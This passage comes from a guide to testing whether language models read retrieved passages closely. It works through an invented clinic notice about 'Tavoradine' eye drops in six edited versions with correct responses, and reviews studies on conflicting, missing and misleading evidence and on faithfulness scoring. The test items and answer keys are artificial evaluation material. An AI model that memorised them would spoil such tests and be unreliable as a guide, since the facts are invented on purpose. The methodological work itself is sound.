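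Real pages differ in length, style, source and clarity all at once, so a tester who compares them can't tell which difference mattered. Hagström and colleagues looked for a single feature that would predict how much the models used a passage and found only weak relationships. A tester can regain some control by editing one detail in a real page.

A true, unedited passage can also conflict with a model's memory if it reports a fact that has changed since the model was trained. Hagström and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found retrieval systems struggle most with facts that change over time. Before using such a passage, the tester has to check with a closed-book baseline that the model still gives the old answer, because a stated training cutoff is only a rough guide to what a model has learned. The passage may not work as a test for the next model, which may already know the new answer.

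Invented facts are the best starting point for the six versions, because no version is more accurate than another. The tester can then write a second set about well-known facts to see whether the results hold when the model has already learned an answer that conflicts with the passage.

### One passage in six versions

Suppose a tester writes this notice about an imaginary clinic and an imaginary drug:

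> Ellerby Road Clinic has changed its supplier of Tavoradine eye drops. Deliveries now arrive on Tuesdays, and the pharmacist checks each box against the order. Once a bottle is open, staff write the date on it and keep it in the refrigerator. A nurse throws opened bottles away after 28 days. Until then, they must stay upright. Patients who need a second bottle should ask at the front desk.

The question is where staff keep an opened bottle of Tavoradine. For every version, the model gets the same instruction to answer only from the notice, point out any conflict in it that affects the answer, and say so if the notice gives no answer.

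| Version | Change to the notice | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | None | In the refrigerator |
| Paraphrase | The third sentence becomes "Staff date each bottle when they open it and store it in the fridge." | In the refrigerator |
| Close substitute | "Refrigerator" becomes "freezer" | In the freezer |
| Distant substitute | "Refrigerator" becomes "cupboard" | In the cupboard |
| Internal contradiction | "Upright" becomes "in the freezer" | The notice gives two conflicting places |
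| Detail removed | "And keep it in the refrigerator" disappears | The notice gives no place |

The intact answer is deliberately guessable, since many opened medicines belong in the refrigerator. No model has stored facts about Tavoradine, but a model may answer from its expectations about medicines in general, and the test should detect when it does. If nothing in the notice suggested a likely answer, a model could answer only by finding the right word, and the test would be too easy.

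The version with the detail removed shows how strong the expectation is. If a model still answers "in the refrigerator", it has guessed, so its correct answer to the intact notice is weak evidence of reading. This checks for guessing better than a closed-book question about Tavoradine does, because the rest of the notice can still suggest an answer.

"Freezer" and "cupboard" are foils, specific answers that are right for an edited notice and wrong for the intact one. A freezer resembles a refrigerator more than a cupboard does. If a model answers "refrigerator" more often when the notice has "freezer" than when it has "cupboard", it shows the pattern psychologists found in people, who miss close substitutes more often than distant ones. Tavoradine is an invented drug, so nothing outside the notice shows where to store it, and a model has no good reason to correct "freezer". If the drug were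 real, a model might have learned that freezing ruins it and treat "freezer" as a slip. When the notice has "freezer", the answer "in the freezer, which is unusual for eye drops" is also correct.

The paraphrase shows how much a model's answers vary when only the wording changes. If the model often answers the intact notice and the paraphrase differently, the new detail may not be why its answer changes after a substitution.

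In the contradictory version, a model that answers only "refrigerator" or only "freezer" has missed the conflict or failed to report it. The model may favour whichever place comes first, so the tester should reverse the order in half of the items. This version has less published work to compare it with. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) mentions one earlier benchmark, FaithEval, whose 4,900 items include inconsistent passages.

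One notice shows only how a model reads one detail. A full test needs many passages, with altered names, dates, doses and negations as well as places. In some, the intact answer should be the less expected one, so a model can't do well by always choosing the surprising option. Each version needs its own conversation, because a model that has seen the intact notice could compare the two.

The tester also has to decide which substitutes are close, ideally by asking people to rate how similar each one is to the original word. Ju and colleagues made 99,094 altered passages by having a program replace the answer with a random name, place, date or other item of the same type. In one example, Sri Lanka replaces the Maldives, another island nation in the same ocean. In another, "Kiyomori", a medieval Japanese warlord, replaces Saint Bernadette as the person to whom the Virgin Mary appeared at Lourdes.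 Both substitutes are the right type, but the second is much less similar to the original. If a collection mixes close and distant substitutes, its results can't show which kind models miss.

### Changes that call for a new answer

Models often give the answer to a problem's original version after a one-word change has made that answer wrong. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) reversed a word in the descriptions of 50 public LeetCode programming problems, for example from "max" to "min". They asked six models from early 2025 to write programs for the changed problems, then ran the programs on the tests for the original problems. Only 54 percent of the programs failed these tests. The rest had solved the original problem and ignored the change.

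Even this figure may overstate how often the models noticed the change. They failed between 8 and 15 percent of the problems with the original wording, so some of the failures after an edit were probably ordinary mistakes, which the original tests can't distinguish from correct solutions to the new problem. Each problem was also edited up to ten times in a row, and more programs failed as the edits accumulated, so a single reversed word probably had less effect than the average suggests.

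The edits also left the name of the function the model had to write unchanged. That name usually described the original task, so it could contradict a problem in which a word had been reversed. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced the name with a neutral one, the share of programs that failed the original tests rose from 54 to 66 percent. Some of the apparent insensitivity to the edits was therefore due to conflicting instructions, and the study had not defined a correct response to them.

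Ismailov and Asanova also replaced ordinary words with technical ones, which shows how easily a tester can lose track of the right answer. One problem asked for the number of segments in a text, where a segment is an unbroken run of "non-space characters". In later versions, "characters" became "glyphs", "phonemes" and "morphemes". Every model kept splitting the text at the spaces. They count this as a failure to adapt, but a glyph is a written character, and a program can't identify phonemes, which are units of sound, by looking for spaces in a text. A programmer might reasonably have treated the odd word as a mistake and split the text at the spaces too.

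Logic puzzles avoid this uncertainty because a computer can work out the new answer. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) translated puzzles into formal logic, changed one relation and used a solver program to compute the new answer. A language model then rewrote only the corresponding sentence, changing "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book" to "the blue book is to the left of the yellow book". Only some of these edits changed the puzzle's answer.

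They tested seven open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, small by current standards. On FOLIO, a set of puzzles that ask whether a conclusion follows from several statements, edits that didn't affect the answer changed accuracy by at most 6 percentage points. When an edit changed the answer, six of the seven models lost between 16 and 29 points, and the seventh lost about 5. On puzzles about the order of objects, the largest loss from the same kind of edit was 13 points, and one model improved slightly.

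To see whether the models were repeating old answers, Thatikonda and colleagues counted how often each model gave the old answer after an edit had made it wrong. On FOLIO, the rate ranged from 16 percent for Qwen3-4B to 42 percent for Llama3-8B. These puzzles have only three possible answers, so a model that reasons badly will sometimes give the old one by chance. Qwen3-4B lost almost 23 points but had the lowest rate, which suggests that the edited puzzles were harder for it and that it was not simply repeating what it had learned. Chance matches are less likely in a test with many possible answers, such as places or names.

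The edits that left the correct answer unchanged still changed what the statements meant, so they are not paraphrases. Their results do show why the tester should compare answers item by item. On FOLIO, the accuracy of Gemma3-27B was 81.2 percent before editing and 82.1 percent after two edits. But 27 percent of its answers to the puzzles with two edits had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and these changes largely cancelled out in the average.

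### Passages without the answer

When a passage no longer contains the answer, a model should notice and decline to give one. Before testing this, the tester has to be sure that the answer is gone. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a passage sufficient for a question if it supports a plausible answer, whether or not that answer is true. By this standard, "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the passage adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille. They also count a contradictory passage as insufficient, but the proposed test needs separate responses for a contradiction and a removed answer, because a model may notice one and miss the other.

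Searching the passage for the known answer is not a reliable check. On 115 difficult examples that people had labelled, this search was right 81 percent of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, was right 93 percent of the time when given the definition and one example. Gemini's accuracy is high enough for a first pass through a large set, but not for the final decision about each item.

The models in this study correctly answered between 35 and 62 percent of the questions for which the passage was insufficient. Memory explains much of this, but some correct answers remained after Joren and colleagues excluded the questions a model could answer without a passage. Some questions had only two possible answers, such as whether there would be a total eclipse in the United States that year. Others needed several facts, some of which were in the passage, and the model supplied the rest from memory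 or by inference. In other cases the question was ambiguous and the model guessed the intended meaning, or the automatic scoring was wrong. A question about a removed detail should therefore have many possible answers and depend on a single fact.

Retrieved text can also make a model more likely to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84 percent of the questions without retrieved text and 52 percent with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100 to 19 percent. Some of the drop is desirable, because many passages contained the answer, but the models also gave many wrong answers when the passage lacked the information needed.

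These experiments used different questions for the sufficient and insufficient passages. In the study that also tested altered facts, Zhang and colleagues instead asked each question twice, once with a passage that contained the answer and once with a version in which they had removed or blurred the answer. They told the models to answer only from the passage and to write "I don't know" if the information was missing.

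Of the 39 models, 35 were clearly more likely to answer without sufficient evidence than to decline when the evidence was present. Gemma-4-31B, for example, answered 23 percent of the questions whose answer had been removed and declined 7.5 percent of those whose answer was present. Some of the unsupported answers were correct, so the models must have known or guessed them. In most model families, the larger models did this more often.

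Pairing the questions revealed failures that separate averages would have hidden. Gemma-4-31B gave the correct answer 76.5 percent of the time when it was present and correctly declined 77 percent of the time when it was missing, but did both for the same question only 57.6 percent of the time. More reasoning did not reliably help. When the models reasoned before replying, the share of unsupported answers rose from 28 to 57 percent for Qwen3.6-27B but fell from 32 to 17 percent for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The study did not include the leading commercial models.

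A writer can also keep the words of an answer in a passage without asserting that it is true. Basmov and colleagues changed their sentence about the Zogloxians to say that the group "might have fought for women's rights", or would have done so in a progressive society. Neither version establishes what the Zogloxians fought for, so the models should have declined to answer. GPT-4 and the other models of that generation, except Mixtral, handled "did not" fairly well, but all of them did much worse with "might" and "if". A manual check of ChatGPT's errors on such sentences found that it had ignored the added word in nearly 95 percent of them. Because the sentence still contains the answer, this edit catches a model that only searches for a matching phrase.

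This edit works best with invented facts. When Basmov and colleagues added "might" or "if" to statements that contradicted common knowledge, most models scored higher than they did with invented facts, but apparently for the wrong reason. The models tended to decline to answer whenever a passage contradicted common knowledge, and declining happened to be correct here.

### Finding what is missing

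*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gives a model an original document and a copy with about 10 percent of the lines or numbers missing, and the model has to list what was removed. This resembles the psychologists' text-change test, but both versions stay in the model's input, whereas people have to remember the first one. Because the model is told that something is missing, the test measures how well it compares texts on instruction, not whether it would notice a missing detail while answering a question.

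The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code. Scores range from 0 to 100 and fall when a model overlooks missing lines or lists lines that are still there. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2. It scored 95.4 on numbers and 87.3 on poems, but only 30.9 on code, where no model scored above 40. A short conventional program could solve the task perfectly. All 14 models are from 2025 or earlier.

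Models found added lines much more easily than missing ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines into the poems instead of removing them, three models scored about 99.5. On missing lines, the same models had scored 73.5, 32.8 and 30.2. But the added lines came from the Harry Potter books, so they would have looked out of place in a poem. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap arose because lines were added rather than removed, and how much because the added lines were out of place. Adding lines by the same poet would make the comparison fairer.

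Marking the gaps also made omissions easier to find. When the researchers put the words "missing line" at each gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3. A tester who removes a detail should therefore close the gap completely, because a row of dots or an unfinished sentence would signal that something is missing.

### Faults that spoil a test item

Most bad items come from edits that change the answer but not the rest of the passage. The program that Ju and colleagues used replaced every mention of the original name but left pronouns and shortened forms alone. In a passage about the actor David Soul's birthplace, replacing "Chicago" with "Amritsar" produced "Amritsar, Illinois" and "the Amritsar White Sox". The state and the baseball team still point to Chicago, so a model that answers "Chicago" may have read the passage more carefully than one that answers "Amritsar".

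Automatic checks miss faults like these. Ju and colleagues audited 200 altered passages, and all passed, but the checks only confirmed that the new name was present, the old one was absent, and the text had changed while staying about the same length. The audit also covered only one of the two sources of questions. In an example the paper prints from the other source, the question is which island group uses the rufiyaa. The expected answer is Sri Lanka, but the passage still gives the Maldives.

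A substitute can also fail because it is true of the original situation. "Drink" for "cider" had this problem in the text-change experiments. In the clinic notice, "cold cabinet" would be a poor substitute for "refrigerator", because a refrigerator is a cold cabinet. The tester can check by asking whether both sentences could describe the same bottle at the same time. If they could, the two versions don't require different answers.

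Some edits produce sentences that nobody would write. Thatikonda and colleagues kept their program from changing "and" to "or" in the FOLIO puzzles because "and" often joined two properties of the same thing. It makes sense to say that something is a game and is *The Legend of Zelda*, but not that it is a game or is *The Legend of Zelda*. Awkward text can affect a model's answer even when the meaning is clear. Hagström and colleagues found that the models they tested assigned unusually low probabilities to the words of one artificial collection, and suspect this partly explains why the models moved away from its evidence.

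Another fault is visible only in the set of passages as a whole. If the passages with answers come from one source and those without come from another, a model can learn to tell the sources apart instead of reading. Zhang and colleagues showed this by training Llama-3.1-8B on questions that needed several facts and questions that needed only one. In one training set, all the several-fact questions had their answers in the passage and none of the single-fact questions did. The model trained on this set declined 62 percent of new single-fact questions whose answer was in the passage, and answered 63 percent of new several-fact questions whose answer was missing.

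When they reversed the arrangement, the errors reversed too, and the model declined 96 percent of the several-fact questions it should have answered. After training on both versions of each question, it declined only 8 to 11 percent of the answerable questions of either kind, and answered 14 to 18 percent of those it should have declined. The experiment was about training data, but a mismatched test has a similar weakness, because a model could score well by responding to the style of the question. Making all six versions from one passage removes this shortcut. The person or program that alters the passages should also lightly edit the intact ones, so that signs of editing don't reveal which were altered.

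People should check every version before it is used to test a model. At least two readers who don't know the intended answer should each read one version of a passage, answer the question and mark any wording that seems odd. If they disagree with each other or with the answer key, the tester should rewrite the item or drop it. The tester should also search the web for the invented names, in case any are real. Many items will fail these checks. Zhang and colleagues had a language model remove the answers from passages, and two postgraduate students who checked the results kept 762 of 1,000 passages in one set and 791 of 1,000 in another.

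## Varying the conditions under which the model reads

The six versions of the clinic notice test whether a model reads one detail under only one set of conditions. A tester can check whether the factors that affect human readers also affect a model by keeping the question and the notice fixed and changing one condition at a time. Each condition has a human counterpart, though never an exact one.

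| Condition | How to vary it | Human counterpart | Where the analogy is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Move the sentence with the detail to the beginning, middle or end | A word at the front of a sentence stands out more | People often answer from memory, while a model still has the whole passage in its input |
| Grammatical prominence | Make the detail the main point of its sentence or an aside | People catch more errors in focused words and main clauses | The question already shows which detail matters |
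| Competing passages | Add passages about similar things | People miss wrong words that suit the situation | The human studies changed how well the wrong word fits, not how many other texts offer an answer |
| Total length | Add unrelated text | People noticed fewer contradictions in longer texts | People tire and forget, and a model does neither in the same sense |
| Second task | Ask for something else as well | Readers noticed fewer changes in harder sentences | A second task may not use up any limited resource in a model |
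| Instruction | Change how far the model should trust the passage | People who must be accurate miss fewer errors | The instruction can change which answer is correct |
| Amount of reasoning | Turn reasoning off, or raise and lower it | People miss fewer errors without a time limit | People can use the time to reread, while a model writes new text that may itself mislead it |

People also read more thoroughly when they expect detailed questions. The nearest equivalent for a model is to put the question before the passage. In most language models, the representation of each word depends only on the text before it, so a question at the end cannot affect how the model processes the passage.

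### Two instructions and three positions

In RAG-Stress, Zhou and colleagues varied the instruction and the position of the detail together. They tested fifteen systems: seven large models available through commercial interfaces, four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four models trained to use search engines. They turned live search off and supplied fixed passages, so differences in searching could not affect the results.

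The procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers each question without documents, as a closed-book baseline.
2. The researchers edit one statement in a passage so that it supports a foil of the same type as the right answer.
3. They place that statement near the beginning, middle or end of the passage.
4. The model answers again under one of two instructions. The strict one makes the documents the primary source of truth, "even if the documents appear mistaken". The soft one tells the model to prefer its own knowledge when the documents conflict with well-known facts.

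In the example about the Aster Institute, the sentence that names the institute's city comes before, between or after the sentences about its first building and its original program. Two instructions and three positions make six conditions, and the model also reads the unedited passage in each one.

The main measure is the misleading rate:

MR(i, p) = 100 × F(i, p) / K

K is the number of questions that the model answered correctly without documents. F(i, p) is the number of those questions for which it gives the foil instead of the original answer under instruction i with the statement in position p. If a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly without documents and then gives the foil for 160 of those 800, its rate is 20 percent. The other 200 questions don't count because the model gave no correct answer for the passage to overturn.

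The strict instruction led to a higher rate than the soft one for every system, in every position, on all three main question sets. The average difference ranged from 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points across the sets. The difference also appeared for all fifteen systems on medical exam questions in English and Chinese. Zhou and colleagues tested two rewordings of the instructions on two models and found similar differences.

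Position had a smaller effect. The table gives the average rates under the strict instruction, in percent.

| Question set | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 31.4 | 30.3 | 37.0 |
| HotpotQA | 35.8 | 32.8 | 41.3 |
| SearchQA | 29.3 | 26.9 | 35.0 |

On average, the rate was highest at the end, lower at the beginning and lowest in the middle under both instructions, but individual models did not always show this order. GPT-5.6 had almost the same rate in all three positions on TriviaQA (20.4, 20.7 and 19.9 percent). A closer check on 300 questions with each of two models supported only part of the order. Under the strict instruction, the rate was about 10 points higher at the end than in the middle, and about 7 points higher than at the beginning. The differences between beginning and middle could have been due to chance, as could all the differences under the soft instruction.

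These results concern the order of sentences. No published test of how models read supplied evidence seems to have varied a sentence's grammar so that the detail is either its main point or an aside.

### When the foil is the right answer

Despite the name, whether a lower "misleading rate" is better depends on the instruction. Under the soft instruction, a model should keep a well-known fact when a passage contradicts it, so giving the foil is a mistake. Under the strict one, the foil is the faithful answer, and a model that always followed the instruction would score close to 100 percent.

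On TriviaQA, GPT-5.6 gave the passage's answer an average of about 8 percent of the time under the soft instruction and 20 percent under the strict one. The strict result is good if the goal is to resist false documents, but poor if the goal is to be faithful to the evidence. Search-R1, one of the models trained to search, averaged about 50 percent under the strict instruction, so it was more faithful but also easier to mislead.

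Not all the remaining answers were failures to read. Some edits were faulty. When people checked 200 edited TriviaQA passages, 91.5 percent met all the criteria, such as supporting the foil and not revealing the original answer. The model also received unedited passages, which may have repeated the original answer. In a separate experiment, where the researchers made sure that the other passages contained neither answer, Llama-3-8B gave the foil 64.5 percent of the time under the strict instruction, compared with about 38 percent in the main evaluation. The two experiments used different questions and setups, so this comparison is only suggestive.

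The wording of the instruction probably matters too. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave eight models a single document with a false answer and told them to answer only from the document. The models gave the document's answer 97.8 percent of the time on average and never insisted on the true one. Half of the 200 questions were about famous subjects, so the models were not following the document simply because they had no other answer available. A test of reading should use an instruction like "only from the document", which leaves less room for interpretation than "primary source of truth".

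In their separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues found no clear sign that a strict instruction helps a model correct its own wrong answer when the passage is right. The strict instruction raised the share of foils by 14.0 points for Llama-3-8B and 9.7 for Qwen3-8B. But when the passages were intact, it did not reliably increase correct answers to questions the models had got wrong without documents. The soft instruction already allowed the models to use the passage, and they got about 73 percent of these questions right under it.

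### Competing passages and total length

A search that returns twenty passages about eye drops lengthens the input and adds many sentences that look as if they could answer the question. To separate the two effects, a tester has to change how many of these sentences the input contains without changing its length.

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) did this with two small open models in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*. Each input had one 50-word excerpt with the answer and 19 excerpts without it. In the hard condition, the 19 were those BM25, a standard keyword search method, ranked highest for the question. In the control condition, the researchers kept four of these and took the other 15 from much further down the ranking. Inputs in the two conditions were almost equally long.

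| Model | Only the excerpt with the answer | 19 close competitors | 4 close and 15 weaker competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 52.5 | 24.5 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5 | 22.0 | 26.5 |

With weaker competitors, Phi-2 regained 6 of the 28 percentage points it had lost in exactly correct answers. Qwen regained 4.5 of the 29.5 points it had lost, a gain that could be due to chance. When replies only had to contain the answer, the gains were 7 and 9 points, both statistically significant. Competition therefore does some harm even when length stays the same.

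The rest of the loss may not be due to length, because the control condition still had four close competitors and the other 15 excerpts were real text that might contain plausible answers. The effect also depends on how long each excerpt is. When excerpts had 80 words instead of 50, weaker competitors did not improve Qwen's exact score. Repantis and colleagues suggest that longer excerpts make it clearer which one contains the answer.

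Neutral filler gives a better estimate of the effect of length. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a sentence such as *The secret code of the river is 4821* in a longer text and asked five small open models for the code. Qwen2.5-1.5B was at least 96 percent accurate, even with 32,000 tokens, when the filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Its accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 percent when the filler was made of sentences like the one with the code.

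However, most of that loss came from sentences that gave a different code for the same river. In inputs of up to about 2,000 tokens, the models were 97 to 100 percent accurate without such sentences and 25 to 52 percent accurate with at least one. Nothing in the text shows which code is right, so a "wrong" answer is not evidence of shallow reading, though a careful reader would point out the contradiction. Sentences about the codes of other things, which are a fairer test of competition, barely reduced accuracy. Liu could test this only in short inputs, because all the longer ones also contained conflicting codes for the river.

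Liu explains the loss by attention, the mechanism through which a transformer weighs different tokens. If s is the score of the evidence and s₁, s₂ and so on are the scores of the other tokens, the evidence receives the share

a = exp(s) / (exp(s) + exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

Many irrelevant tokens with low scores hardly reduce this share, while a few close copies of the evidence can halve it. Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of 1/a explained between 35 and 58 percent of the variation in the loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the length explained at most 8 percent. But Liu measured attention without changing it, so the result doesn't show that lost attention caused the errors.

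Du and colleagues had earlier concluded that input length in itself lowers accuracy. They hid the filler from the model's attention but kept the gap it made between the other words, and accuracy still fell. Liu reproduced that fall on multiple-choice exam questions, then showed that hiding text may itself lower accuracy. In the task with the codes, hidden filler lowered accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while the same filler did not lower it when the model could see it.

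Length can still matter in tasks that require more than finding a sentence. On the exam questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1 percent without filler, 57.5 percent with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text and 36.0 percent with the same amount of blank space. The kind of filler can affect the score, so a tester should report it.

For the clinic notice, a test could compare three additions of equal length: neutral text, notices about other matters at the clinic, and notices about where staff keep other eye drops. The notices about other eye drops must not mention Tavoradine, or the test would become a test of contradictions.

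### Adding a second task

A second task also needs a control, because it makes the prompt longer. In the experiment with sums between the words, the added text alone seemed to explain the drop for most models. With the clinic notice, a tester could add a list of sums to every prompt but ask the model to solve them in only half the prompts. The order of the two tasks should vary too, since a model that writes out the sums first has more text between the notice and its answer about the notice.

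Extra material may also change how much a model reasons. *Reasoning Shift: How Context Silently Shortens LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares a problem given alone with the same kind of problem given alongside an unrelated one or after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays. If such additions shorten reasoning, a drop in accuracy may come from the shorter reasoning rather than from the added load or the length of the input, so testers should record reasoning length in every condition.

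### Whether more reasoning means closer reading

The evidence on reasoning is mixed, partly because the studies test different things. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about 100 Wikipedia passages, then replaced the names, numbers and dates with invented ones and asked the corresponding questions. A model that relied only on the passage should do equally well on both versions. All nine models did worse on the invented version for questions that required some reasoning and whose answers had changed.

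Roh and Han (2026), in *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, studied models that search for documents and decide which to open. These models sometimes answered after seeing only the short excerpts in the search results. In those cases, the models literally did not read the documents, because the full text never entered their input.

The table also includes two studies from earlier sections. The questions in the last two rows come from MuSiQue, the question set on which models most often skipped the documents.

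| Study | Task | Comparison | Result with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madhusudan and colleagues | Simple questions about sentences with six nested clauses | Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended reasoning | Advantage of plausible sentences fell from 38 points to 3 |
| Tighidet and colleagues | Questions about real and invented versions of a passage | GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high effort | Accuracy on invented versions was 87.7, 89.9 and 88.3 percent; the advantage of real versions remained |
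| Zhang and colleagues | Questions whose answer is missing from the passage | Two Qwen models without and with reasoning | Unsupported answers rose from 28 to 57 percent in one model and fell from 32 to 17 percent in the other |
| Roh and Han | Searching for and opening documents | GPT-5-mini at minimal and medium effort | Wrong answers after too little reading fell from 57.0 to 21.7 percent of questions |
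| Roh and Han | The same | Gemini 2.5 Flash without and with up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning | Answers given without opening any document became 42.6 points more common |

More reasoning helped most with the nested sentences, where the difficulty is working out who did what. It did not reliably help models rely on the evidence when they could answer from memory or by guessing. In the study by Tighidet and colleagues, a version of OLMo trained to reason scored 15.0 points higher than the ordinary version on the real passages and 12.6 points higher on the invented ones, so it became more accurate without becoming less dependent on familiar content. The two versions also differ in their training, so the extra reasoning may not explain the whole gain.

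Roh and Han's two results are opposite, although the task and the questions were the same. The models and their reasoning settings both differed, so the study cannot show which difference caused the disagreement. It does show that an effect found in one model may reverse in another.

Roh and Han tested two ways of getting GPT-5-mini to open a document before answering. At minimal effort, telling the model to do so made it skip the documents less often, but accuracy rose more when the software rejected any answer given before the model had opened one. That rule raised accuracy by 3.2 to 9.4 points, depending on the question set. At medium effort, the model already opened documents more reliably, and the rule brought no gain in a smaller test of 100 questions per set.

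A model can also follow its earlier reasoning instead of the evidence. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, had models reason about one version of a passage, then swapped in another version before the final answer. When a model continued from its own reasoning, it usually repeated the outdated conclusion. When a new request supplied the same reasoning followed by the current passage, the three models tested both ways followed the passage 29.9 to 60.6 points more often. Part of the improvement came from putting the passage last. Letting a model reason again solved the problem in most cases, but telling it to verify the old reasoning did not. If a model misstates a detail early in its reasoning, the later steps may likewise rely on the misstatement instead of the passage.

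Reasoning sometimes only changes which source a model follows. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, gave twelve models a text and a set of short database entries that contradicted it. Models that answered directly tended to follow the entries, even when these were false, while step-by-step reasoning could shift them towards the text. That shift helps only when the text is the accurate source, so it isn't necessarily a sign of closer reading.

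A model's reasoning may also mention a problem that its answer leaves out. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave five models documents that contradicted answers the models had got right without them. Only about a third of the new answers mentioned the conflict. Gemini and two open models mentioned it much more often in their reasoning than in their answers, while Claude did the reverse. A test that scores only final answers would miss some of the conflicts that the first three models mentioned in their reasoning.

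None of these studies gives a model a passage with a close substitute and varies only the amount of reasoning. Whether more reasoning makes a model less likely to read "freezer" as "refrigerator" is still unknown.

### A small experiment on emphasis and similarity

In the text-change experiments, people were especially likely to miss a change when a word was replaced with one of similar meaning and the sentence did not emphasise it. The following proposed experiment, which is not a published procedure, would test whether models show the same pattern.

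To keep the experiment small, the proposal varies only emphasis and the detail. Two levels of emphasis and three versions of the detail make six conditions. Adding three positions and two levels each of competition, length, second task, instruction and reasoning would require 6 × 3 × 2⁵ = 576 prompts for every passage. Each prompt contains one notice, followed by the question, with an instruction to answer only from the notice, and the level of reasoning is the same for every prompt.

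In the clinic notice, the third sentence now says only that staff write the date on an opened bottle. One of these sentences follows it:

| Version | Place in focus | Place not in focus |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Where staff keep opened bottles is in the refrigerator. | It is staff who keep opened bottles in the refrigerator. |
| Close substitute | Where staff keep opened bottles is in the freezer. | It is staff who keep opened bottles in the freezer. |
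| Distant substitute | Where staff keep opened bottles is in the cupboard. | It is staff who keep opened bottles in the cupboard. |

The sentences on the left present the place as new information. Those on the right emphasise who does the work and treat the place as already known. The place comes last in all six, so its position does not change with the emphasis. The question is about the place, so it comes after the notice to avoid drawing attention to the place in advance.

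Let M(s, f) be the percentage of altered passages for which the model still gives the intact answer, with substitute s and focus f. The effect of emphasis on close substitutes is

E(close) = M(close, not in focus) − M(close, in focus)

A positive value means that the model misses close substitutes more often when they are not in focus. Comparing this with the same effect for distant substitutes shows whether similarity makes emphasis more important:

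I = E(close) − E(distant)

Suppose a model misses 12 percent of close substitutes out of focus and 6 percent in focus, but only 3 and 2 percent of distant ones. E(close) is then 6 points, E(distant) is 1 point and I is 5 points, which would match the human pattern. If the model also answers the intact passages less accurately when the place is out of focus, the wording itself is causing difficulty.

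The main risk is that strong models will make too few errors. With 200 passages and a miss rate of 2 percent, a condition would produce only four errors. A pilot can show whether the test needs to be made harder, for instance by adding notices about other eye drops to all six conditions. The test should also produce some errors with distant substitutes. If the model never misses those, emphasis cannot reduce its errors on them any further, and the value of I could be positive just because close substitutes are harder to notice.

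## Scoring the answers

The model produces a reply for every version of the clinic notice under every condition, and each reply needs a score. The most common automatic measure, the faithfulness score, can be perfect even when a reply misses the altered detail. A better scheme checks each reply directly for that detail, counts false alarms on unaltered passages, and treats each passage as one data point, no matter how many times the model reads it.

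### Supported answers that miss the point

Ispas, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, set out the usual calculation. One language model splits the answer into short statements. Another step, also done by a model, marks each statement as passed if it follows directly from the passage and as failed if it doesn't. The score is

faithfulness = passed / (passed + failed)

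For example, the answer "Albert Einstein was born in Barcelona Spain, 1879" contains three statements, about the country, the city and the year. If, according to the passage, he was born in Germany in 1879, only the year is supported and the score is one third.

The formula measures how much of an answer has support, but not whether it answers the question. If a model is asked where staff keep an opened bottle of Tavoradine, it could reply that staff write the date on it and a nurse throws it away after 28 days. Both statements have support, so the reply scores 1 without naming a place. With the contradictory notice, "in the refrigerator" can also score 1, because one sentence supports it and the formula doesn't count the sentence that contradicts it.

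Long answers also hide errors when the score is the share of statements that are correct. Suppose the notice includes "freezer", and a model writes nine correct statements about deliveries and dates and one that puts the bottle in the refrigerator. The answer scores 0.9 despite getting the only important detail wrong. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by failing the whole answer if any claim fails. Its checker also separates claims the passage contradicts from claims it doesn't support. This suits the six versions of the notice, because "in the refrigerator" contradicts the version with "freezer" but is only unsupported by the version without that detail.

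On one set of 408 answers, this checker detected 72 percent of those with an unsupported claim. The human labels that researchers use to judge such checkers are also incomplete. When two researchers relabeled 2,675 answers, they found 1.68 times as many unfaithful cases as the original labels recorded. Any checker that starts from the claims in an answer will also miss what the answer leaves out.

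Some versions of the score even favour a model that has no evidence. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) compared five ways of searching medical abstracts for material on 250 questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and marked them. As a baseline, it answered the same questions with no passages.

| Condition | Faithfulness | How directly the answer addresses the question |
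|---|---|---|
| Five search methods | 0.893 to 0.902 | 0.658 to 0.701 |
| No passages | 0.978 | 0.287 |

The baseline, which had no passages, scored higher on faithfulness than every search method. Bal and Puhan call this an artefact of the software they used, which counts a claim against an answer only if the passages contradict it. The formula of Ispas and colleagues requires the passages to support each claim, so all of the baseline's claims would have failed. Two tools can therefore give the same answer opposite faithfulness scores, and a tester has to find out how a tool treats claims that the passages neither support nor contradict.

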